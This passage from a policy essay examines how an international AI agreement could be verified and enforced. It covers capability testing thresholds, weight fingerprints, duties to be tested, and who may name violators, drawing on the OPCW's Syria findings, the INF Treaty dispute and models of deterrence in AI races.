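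A safety margin can account for some of the statistical uncertainty. The top of METR's interval for the 11.3-hour estimate is 40 hours, about three and a half times the estimate. If an agreement required the top of the interval to stay below 24 hours, a model with similar uncertainty would need an estimate below about 7 hours. This would give the developer a reason to pay for more testing, since a narrower interval would let it build a more capable model.

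However, the rule would also cover many harmless models. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest score was about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, so a 7-hour limit would forbid models that people already use. Companies are unlikely to accept that unless they see a serious danger just above the limit.

Tests during training would help catch a model before it crosses the limit. Suppose a model's time horizon doubles each time its total training compute triples. If the tester examines the model at every tripling, the horizon can at most double between tests, so a developer that has to stop at 12 hours will stay below 24. If the tester waits until the compute has grown ninefold, the horizon can quadruple, and the developer would have to stop at 6 hours. Unfinished models are harder to test, however, because they haven't had the later training that makes them useful. The tester would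 have to add a short version of that training or allow a larger margin.

A company could still submit a weaker model than the one it uses. To prevent this, it could give the tester a digital fingerprint of the weights, which an inspector would later compare with the weights running in the data centre. Any further training changes the fingerprint, so the company would have to file a new one whenever it updated the model.

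### Keeping a copy for later

Sports authorities store athletes' samples for up to ten years so that laboratories can retest them with better methods. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics led to sanctions against more than 100 athletes. Testers also split each sample between two bottles, and an athlete who disputes the result can ask a laboratory to test the second.

Developers could keep a sealed copy of every model they submit, so that a second tester could examine the same weights if a developer disputed a verdict. The copy should stay with the developer, because the weights are valuable and each extra copy is another one that could be stolen. The verifier would need only a fingerprint of the weights to detect a substitution. The developer would also have to keep the surrounding software, since a test score can't be reproduced without it.

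Retesting is less fair to a developer than to an athlete, because an athlete who fails a retest has usually taken the banned drug, while a developer may not have known what its model could do. A better test in 2029 might show that a model from 2027 had been above the limit. The agreement could reasonably require the developer to withdraw the model, but punish the developer only if records showed that it had known or had interfered with the original test. Deleting the stored copy early should itself be a breach, because otherwise a guilty developer would gain by doing so.

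### A duty to be tested

Even with these precautions, a company accused of exceeding a threshold can dispute the measurement. This is much harder if the agreement also requires the company to have its model tested.

| Duty | What an accuser has to prove | How the company might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Submit every covered model by a set date | The date passed and the tester received nothing | "This model isn't covered" |
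| Give the tester everything on an agreed list | Something on the list is missing | "The request went beyond the list" |
| Stop training until the tester publishes a verdict | Training continued | "Those chips were doing something else" |
| Keep the time horizon below 24 hours | The model's ability exceeds 24 hours | "The tasks, the software or the treatment of cheating was wrong" |

The first reply is easier to answer if the agreement's coverage doesn't depend on a model's capabilities. Under Anthropic's June proposal, coverage would depend partly on revenue and research spending, which auditors can check in a company's accounts. A spending rule also stays useful for longer than a compute threshold, because a lab that trains its models more efficiently may still spend over $1 billion on research. But it would not cover a small company that copied a large one's methods.

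The penalty for refusing a test must be at least as large as the penalty a company expects from taking it. Suppose the penalty for exceeding the threshold is 4 points, but a company over the limit has only an even chance of failing the test. Its expected penalty from taking the test is then 2 points, so it will refuse if the penalty for refusing is 1 point but take the test if that penalty is 3. In sport, an athlete who refuses to give a sample can receive a four-year ban, the same as for deliberate doping.

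A case from swimming shows how a party can still dispute a refusal. In September 2018 testers visited the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang at home. He gave blood but then questioned the testers' credentials, and a guard broke the container with a hammer. A panel of the swimming federation cleared him because of faults in the testers' paperwork. A higher sports court then banned him for eight years. A Swiss court overturned that ruling because one of the judges appeared biased, and a second hearing reduced the ban to four years and three months. The parties agreed on what had happened to the blood but argued for almost three years about whether the testers had the right papers.

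AI companies could raise similar objections, and some would be justified. A Chinese developer, for example, might reasonably refuse to send its weights to an American tester. A joint team could instead run the test inside the developer's building, on a computer that the team had checked. The developer might learn the tasks and train its next model on them, so the team would need new tasks each time.

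Partial cooperation is harder to judge than an outright refusal. A company could admit the tester but answer questions slowly, or provide software that kept breaking down. Each delay might have an innocent explanation. Fixed deadlines for each item would help, as would a rule that any test unfinished by the final date counts as a refusal unless the tester caused the delay.

A duty to be tested doesn't make anyone slow down. thezvi notes that the major labs already test their models before release, and doubts that tests or audits will constrain them. If a law only required testing, every company could comply and then release a dangerous model. The testing duty has to be combined with the third duty in the table, so that a developer may not continue without a favourable verdict. Companies will still dispute the tester's results, but the model stays on hold during the dispute, and a company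 that continues anyway has broken the rule even if it was right about the result.

This arrangement fails if nobody knows the model exists, because a company can't refuse a test that no one has asked for. So the tester depends on inspectors who track compute. The agreement could require a test of any model trained with compute above a set threshold, or by a company that spends more than a set amount on research. An inspector who found an unreported training run above the compute threshold could then report a breach without knowing what the model could do.

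## Who names the violator, on what proof, and with what effect

An inspector who finds an unreported training run has evidence of a breach, but somebody still has to name the violator publicly. If a rival does it, others may suspect its motives. A committee that includes the accused and decides by consensus may never reach a verdict. Drafters have to decide who may make the accusation and how much proof it requires. They also need some reason to think that naming one violator will deter others.

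### Four kinds of accuser

| Who declares the breach | Access to evidence | Speed | Independence | How the accused can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party for itself | Its own intelligence, which it may be unable to publish | Days or weeks | Low, because the accuser is often a rival | It can't, but it can deny everything |
| A vote of the parties | Whatever inspectors and other members share | Months | Mixed, because members protect their allies | With a veto or enough friends |
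| A standing technical body | Inspections and records, if the treaty grants them | Months or years | High, if no party controls its staff or budget | By refusing entry or ending its mandate |
| Independent experts | Public data, and whatever the accused lets them see | Weeks to years | High, unless the accused pays them | By withholding access or permission to publish |

A government acting alone can make an accusation quickly, but it still has to convince others. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. Some scientists concluded that the "yellow rain" offered as evidence was bee droppings. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, writes that the episode led many friendly governments to conclude that they couldn't trust America to keep its evidence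 straight. In 2003, the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons that it turned out not to have.

A vote spreads the responsibility, but the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose lab A breaks an agreement among five labs, and the other four vote on whether it did. Each voter has an independent 90 percent chance of recognising the breach. They convict A 66 percent of the time if all four must agree, and 95 percent of the time if three votes are enough. If one of the four is A's ally and always votes no, they can never convict A unanimously, and they convict it only 73 percent of the time under the three-vote rule.

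Members of the World Trade Organization adopt a ruling on a trade dispute automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the loser can't block it alone. The United States later stopped this system by refusing to approve new appeal judges. Since December 2019, the appeals body has had too few judges to hear a case, and a government that loses can leave the ruling unresolved by appealing. An AI agreement with a similar panel would need a rule that fills empty seats automatically.

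When an agreement has only two parties, they can't settle a dispute by majority vote. The United States and Iran, which had no diplomatic relations, dealt with this in 1981 by creating a tribunal of nine judges to settle financial claims between them. Each government appoints three judges, and those six choose the other three. The United States and China could set up an AI panel in the same way, although either would find a ruling about secret training much harder to accept than an order to pay money.

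In the most promising arrangement, a technical body establishes what happened and names the violator, and the parties vote only on how to respond. The accused's allies can then block a penalty but not the finding. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a weaker version of this arrangement. Its inspectors report the facts, but its board of governments decides whether they amount to non-compliance. In November 2003 the agency reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for many years. The board didn't formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, partly because European governments were negotiating with Iran.

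### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the best example of a technical body that gained the power to name violators. It oversees a treaty that almost every state has joined, including Syria, which joined in 2013 under pressure after a deadly chemical attack, according to The Journal (2023). When reports of further attacks followed, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions, but these could confirm only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017*.

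For a time, a joint body of the UN and the OPCW named perpetrators. It implicated the Syrian government in four of the six incidents it investigated. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in the Security Council in 2017, according to Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. Syria and Russia opposed the change (Al-Monitor, 2023) but couldn't veto it, because the chemical weapons treaty lets a two-thirds majority decide such questions.

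The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that party was responsible. International commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard, which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. For its report on the attack in the town of Douma, the team listed possible explanations, tested each against the evidence and had outside experts examine that evidence (OPCW, 2023). It dismissed the claim that rebels and rescue workers had staged the attack with fake cylinders and bodies brought from elsewhere.

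The table lists the main findings against the Syrian air force. The Ltamenah findings come from the text printed by Al-Bab (2020), the Saraqib finding from OPCW (2021), and the Douma finding from UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

| Attack | What the team concluded | Time until it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | A helicopter from Hama airbase dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof, affecting at least 30 people | 3 years |
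| Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | An Su-22 aircraft from Shayrat airbase dropped a sarin bomb, affecting at least 60 people | 3 years |
| Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | A helicopter under the control of a unit called the Tiger Forces dropped at least one chlorine cylinder, affecting 12 people | 3 years, 2 months |
| Douma, 7 April 2018 | At least one air force helicopter took part in a chlorine attack that killed 43 people | 4 years, 9 months |

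These findings are precise enough that Syria could contest them with flight records, if it had any that contradicted them. The team's coordinator, Santiago Oñate-Laborde, said that attacks of such a strategic nature would have happened only on orders from the higher military command, according to the Times of Israel. Syria would have been responsible even without such orders, because its air force is an organ of the state.

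The consequences for Syria were slow and mild. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the 2020 report as the first in which the OPCW's secretariat formally charged a member with breaking the ban on using chemical weapons. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria didn't comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote. Syria denied using chemical weapons and refused to recognise the team. Russia had blocked Security Council attempts to order an International Criminal Court investigation, according to The Irish Times' *Syrian air force blamed for deadly chlorine attack in Douma* (2023). President Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

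The most forceful response to the Douma attack came long before the team's report. A week after the attack, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites, based on their own intelligence. The OPCW's finding could still persuade governments that distrusted those three, and prosecutors may use it for decades. In 2024 the team also blamed Islamic State for a mustard gas attack, which makes the team harder to dismiss as a tool of Assad's enemies.

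During a war, the OPCW's members had to add the power to name perpetrators, despite opposition from the government that would be named. They succeeded only because their treaty allowed majority decisions. The parties to an AI agreement should grant this power at the start, when none of them knows who will be accused first.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Each party had to make its own accusations, and nobody had the authority to rule on a breach. The two sides could discuss complaints in a Special Verification Commission, but either could refuse to agree.

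In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) notes that the United States gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence. American officials had reportedly noticed worrying activity as early as 2008 and had been raising it with Russia since 2013, but Russia denied any violation.

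The INF Treaty let a party test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains how Russia used this exception. Russia first flew the missile, the 9M729, well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either test could look legal, and the breach became clear only to someone who knew that both involved the same missile. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that this partly explains why the Obama administration hadn't released a "smoking gun".

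To prove that the missiles were the same, the United States would probably have had to show how it recognised them. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the Americans had detected the violation. The United States therefore asked its allies to believe an accusation without showing them most of the proof, and they took more than four years to endorse it.

| Date | What the United States had disclosed | What NATO said publicly |
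|---|---|---|
| 2014 | That Russia had a forbidden cruise missile | Russia should comply fully with the treaty |
| Late 2017 | The missile's name | A Russian missile raised serious concerns |
| Mid-2018 | What kinds of evidence it had given Russia, including test coordinates and the names of companies | A violation was the most plausible explanation |
| December 2018 | How Russia had disguised the tests | Russia was violating the treaty |

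Naming the missile helped. Christopher Ford, a White House official, named it in a speech in November 2017 (CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*). According to Coats, Russia didn't admit that the missile existed until after this, and then claimed that it couldn't fly far enough to break the treaty. Some allies could also check the accusation themselves. The Dutch government told its parliament in November 2018 that its own intelligence confirmed the violation. Coats travelled to Brussels that week to brief NATO officials, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*.

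The allies may have had a reason besides the evidence for their final step. President Trump had announced in October that the United States would leave the treaty, so they had to either back the United States or blame it for the treaty's collapse.

In December the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. Russia offered to display the missile if the Americans would show that their launchers in Romania couldn't fire cruise missiles. American officials replied that nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it, and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Russia kept its missiles, and the limits no longer applied to either side. Trump had also complained that China, which was never a party, was building such missiles, so the treaty might have ended even without the violation.

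A government that reveals intelligence about a violation may lose the source, because the violator learns what to hide next time. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international body can help if it can receive intelligence, check it and keep it secret. At a closed meeting in February 1993, for example, the IAEA's director showed his board American satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The images persuaded the board to demand access to the sites, but North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

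A breach of an AI agreement could resemble Russia's two tests. A developer might pretrain a model just below a compute limit in one country and finish training it in another, so neither site would report anything illegal. If the agreement required a digital fingerprint of every large model that entered or left a data centre, inspectors could connect the two stages without revealing any intelligence.

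### Matching the response to the evidence

The INF Treaty's parties had few options between talking and leaving the treaty. Baker and colleagues propose five intermediate responses for a verifier with ambiguous evidence. To compare them, suppose a response gains G points if the party is guilty and does H points of harm if it is innocent. If the probability of guilt is g, the response is worthwhile when gG > (1 − g)H, or g > H/(G + H). The table applies this formula to the five responses and to a full penalty, using invented figures for harm.

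| Response | What happens | Harm if innocent, per point gained if guilty | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The party explains itself, ideally to a permanent commission of experts | 0.05 | 5% |
| Focused investigation | The verifier samples more records and interviews more staff at the suspect site | 0.25 | 20% |
| More intrusive checks | People examine material that normally only software sees, in the extreme case the code itself | 0.67 | 40% |
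| Precautionary pause | The party switches off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation | 1.5 | 60% |
| Partial penalty | The other parties impose part of the penalty, or all of it with some probability | 3 | 75% |
| Full penalty | The other parties impose all of it | 9 | 90% |

In the earlier example of three labs with a shared alarm, the shared alarm alone left a 17 percent chance that any particular lab had cheated. At that probability, the verifier should ask all three labs to explain but shouldn't investigate one alone. When lab A's own alarm also sounded, the probability that A had cheated rose to 80 percent, which would justify a pause or a partial penalty. Only a second independent alarm on A, which raised the probability to 98 percent, would justify the full penalty.

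The threshold for a pause should be lower when the danger is greater. If stopping a guilty lab were worth ten points instead of one, a 13 percent chance of guilt would be enough. An accuser could abuse this by describing every suspicion as an emergency, so the agreement should limit how long a pause can last without stronger evidence.

Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties mainly to stop a party from breaking an agreement in small, ambiguous steps. Suppose a company slightly exceeds its compute limit every month, gaining 0.1 points each time, and the evidence for each month never passes 80 percent. If only a full penalty exists, the company gains 1.2 points a year and is never penalized. A penalty of 0.2 points for each suspicious month would make this unprofitable. The verifier should also be able to combine evidence across months. If it starts at 50 percent confidence, six independent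 findings that would each justify only 60 percent on their own would together justify about 92 percent.

Courts face a related problem when the accused controls the evidence. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Britain couldn't prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state in Britain's position may rely more on inference, because the other state has exclusive control of its territory, but the inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000, but the two governments didn't settle the matter until the 1990s.

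An AI agreement could allow similar inferences about a data centre that only its host can enter. They would be weaker than the inference in Albania's case, because a host government may not know what a foreign customer's chips are computing, whereas a lookout can watch a narrow strait for ships laying mines.

### Whether naming a violator deters the next one

The case for public attribution rests on an argument about what a potential violator expects:

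1. Others will believe the finding.
2. They will care about it.
3. They will act together.
4. Their response will cost the violator more than it gained.

A party that expects all four will keep its promise, but the American strategist Fred Iklé doubted that it usually would. His *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. His better-known 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", urged governments to study how a violator might escape the penalty as well as detection.

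Even good evidence may not convince other governments. Roberts points out that they may find it more convenient to argue with the United States about the evidence than to act on it, since accepting it would oblige them to punish someone. A finding by a neutral body removes one excuse for doubt, but these governments would still have a motive to doubt the evidence, because they would still want to avoid punishing the violator.

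Whether other states care about a breach depends on whom it threatens. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. AI breaches may concern more states, because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. But a government with no AI industry might see a dispute over a secret training run as a matter between rich companies, particularly if it expected to buy the resulting model.

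Iklé trusted the premise of joint action least. He thought an injured government might hesitate to punish a breach it couldn't undo if doing so endangered other policies that seemed more promising. He also wrote that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short". Roberts adds that multilateral agreements depend heavily on a few interested states to organise a response. In AI, the states most likely to do so, the United States and China, are also the most likely to be accused.

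Iklé distinguished responses to a violation that restore the situation before the agreement from those that leave the violator worse off. He thought restoration was a poor deterrent, because a violator who is caught only returns to the old arms race, while one who isn't caught gains an advantage.

The payoff table for labs A and B shows when he is right. A lab gets 3 points if both slow down, 4 if it cheats undetected, and 1 if its rival catches it and starts racing again. Cheating then pays only if the chance of being caught is below one third, so losing the agreement is a serious threat. But if a lab cares so little about safety that a joint slowdown is worth only 1.2 points to it, restoration will deter it only if the chance of being caught is above 93 percent. Restoration therefore works on parties that value the agreement, but deterring a party that signed mainly to slow its rivals down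 requires a harsher threat.

Harsher measures also harm those who impose them. Iklé wrote that governments must be visibly ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. The AI equivalent would be a group of companies or states ready to cut a violator off from chips, cloud services and customers, and to accept the loss of business themselves.

Syria is a hard test for the argument. The joint UN-OPCW body first publicly blamed the Syrian government in August 2016, for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015, and every attack in the table above came after that. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after the missile strikes of April 2018, which suggests that force did more than publicity to stop them. But by then the government was winning the war and had less use for chemical weapons.

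Companies should be easier to deter than a government fighting for survival, because their staff, customers and investors can leave. Governments can also sue companies, as California sued OpenAI, so naming a company may hurt it even when the other parties do nothing.

### When publicity leads to more violations

Naming a violator can also encourage others to break the rule. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) describes two ways. In the pessimism mechanism, a party learns that violations are more common than it thought and concludes that breaking the rule would bring little shame. If observers showed that five of the six White House Accord companies had missed their deadlines, for example, the sixth would have less reason to hurry. In the threat mechanism, a party learns that a particular violator endangers it and breaks the rule to defend itself.

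In one model, an enforcer knows more than the other states. It discovers that state A has broken the rules and must decide whether to tell state B. The enforcer should publish if exposure would make A stop, or if B would comply regardless. But if A won't stop and B would respond by cheating too, an enforcer that wants as few violations as possible does better by hiding what it knows.

To test this, Carnegie and Carson used declassified documents to examine how the United States handled 13 nuclear programmes. It concealed what it knew about five: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case, American officials thought that they couldn't stop the programme and that other countries might copy it. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's weapons that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession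 itself". The United States shared what it knew about the other eight. It didn't expect to stop Brazil, for instance, but saw little risk that Brazil's neighbours would build a bomb in response.

Friendship with the violator doesn't explain the pattern well, because neither India nor Iraq was an American ally. Pakistan is a weaker case, since the United States had other reasons to protect it. The documents show that officials feared exposure would lead other countries to build weapons, but not whether it would have. Carnegie and Carson also count private warnings to other governments as publicity. In South Korea's case, American officials quietly consulted nuclear suppliers, leaked some information to newspapers and threatened to withdraw aid. South Korea suspended its programme in 1976. This is good evidence for telling governments that can apply pressure, but weaker evidence for naming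 the violator publicly.

The same dilemma can arise between AI labs. Suppose A and B are in an assurance game, and B slows down because it thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that A is racing. A verifier then discovers that A is racing but can't stop it. B will race too and get 1 point if the verifier reports this, but will keep slowing down and get 0 if the verifier says nothing.

Silence therefore keeps B restrained, to B's disadvantage. A verifier that stayed silent about even one violation would also damage its later reports, because the parties could no longer take its silence as a sign that everyone was complying. Carnegie and Carson recognise this problem and suggest that an international body with less freedom to hide violations may reduce it. They think the earlier American concealment may have been one reason the IAEA gained stronger powers after inspectors discovered the extent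 of Iraq's programme in 1991.

Negotiators of an AI agreement have good reason to require the verifier to publish its findings by a fixed date. The verifier could warn the parties privately first, so that they have a response ready. Publicizing a breach is least likely to lead to more violations when people also learn that the violator has stopped or that the other parties are already acting against it.

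### Sanctions for those who promised

Governments could punish every unsafe developer, or only those that had promised to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares these two policies in a model of an AI race, in which two developers compete for a large prize. In each round a developer either takes precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. If the winner skipped precautions, it loses everything with probability r, the risk of a disaster.

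Two careful developers share the prize, while two reckless ones reach it s times sooner but lose it with probability r. As a pair, they do better by being reckless if s(1 − r) is greater than 1, which means r is less than 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, the risk of losing the prize must be below one third.

Each developer on its own has a stronger reason to be reckless, because a reckless developer wins the whole prize if its rival is careful. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be careful or reckless. A careful developer then gets a quarter of the prize on average, and a reckless one gets three quarters multiplied by s(1 − r). Being careful is better only if r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. When r is between 33 and 78 percent, developers tend to race, although both would gain if both were careful.

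Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. Sanctioning all reckless behaviour makes developers too cautious when risk is low. In another version, developers can promise each other to be careful, and only those that break the promise are sanctioned. At low risk, most developers openly refuse to promise, and they race. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful developers promise, keep their word and punish partners that break theirs. They also race against anyone who refuses to promise, so refusing brings no advantage. At high risk, developers are careful even without a promise. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes instead.

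In the model, a promise helps because it separates developers who take risks openly from those who break a promise. This supports attributing breaches to particular signatories instead of criticising the whole industry. But the model leaves out most of the problems of attribution. Each developer knows exactly what its partner did in the previous round, so none accuses an innocent partner. Each race also has only two developers.

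The model also includes only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster harmed everyone else, a 30 percent risk would be far too high, whatever the developers preferred. Recklessness at low risk is therefore "beneficial" only for the developers, and a government worried about catastrophe should set the boundary much lower or make the promise compulsory.

Finally, the sanction is strong. In the main example, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. When punishing slows the punisher by the same amount, the punisher stops completely and some cheats survive. Public criticism wouldn't slow anyone this much, though losing access to chips might.

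### When the lead comes before the verdict

In Han and colleagues' model, the sanction begins one round after the breach. If it comes later, a cheat can win. In their example, a careful developer moves at a speed of 1 and finishes the race in 100 rounds. If a cheat moves at 1.5 until an institution sanctions it after t rounds, and at 0.5 from then on, by round 100 it has covered 1.5t + 0.5(100 − t), or 50 + t. The cheat therefore finishes first if the sanction comes after round 50. If a weaker sanction only slows the cheat to normal speed, the cheat keeps whatever lead it has gained, however early the sanction comes.

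Real attribution has been much slower. The OPCW took almost five years to name the air force responsible for the Douma attack, and NATO did not agree that Russia's missile broke the treaty until about two years after Russia had deployed it. If a few months' lead in AI let one party dominate the others, neither process would have finished in time. The violator might also be able to ignore the verdict. A company with a decisive lead could pay almost any fine, and a state might use its new systems to defend itself against sanctions.

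The argument for deterrence then fails at its fourth premise, even if everyone believes the finding and wants to act. The response has to come before the lead becomes decisive. The timetable for an AI agreement might be as follows.

| Days after an alarm | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | The accused party must reply |
| 7 | Inspectors must have access to the site |
| 10 | The verifier may order a pause of up to 30 days, without a vote |
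| 30 | The verifier publishes its finding |
| 40 | The pause ends unless the other parties vote to extend it |

If the verifier can stop a lab on weaker proof than a penalty would need, it will sometimes stop an innocent one. Having the other labs pause at the same time would reduce the harm, because the innocent lab would lose a month of work but not fall behind its rivals. Less proof would then be needed to stop a lab. However, a lab that was falling behind might set off an alarm on purpose to stop everyone, so the parties would have to limit how often they all pause together.

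The other parties could still keep a deposit that the violator had paid in advance. But if the expected gain from a decisive lead were 100 points and the violator had a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to be worth more than 200 points to deter a violation. Few companies could afford that, and perhaps no sum would be enough to deter a government that believes its survival is at stake.

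Making each breach smaller may be more practical. If a developer needs approval at every stage of training, it can complete only one unapproved stage before the missing approval exposes it. The stages should be short enough for other parties to respond before the next one matters. This doesn't help with a hidden project that never asks for approval. If the first sign of such a project is the finished model, the other parties will know whom to fear once its owner is named, but it will be too late to deter the breach.
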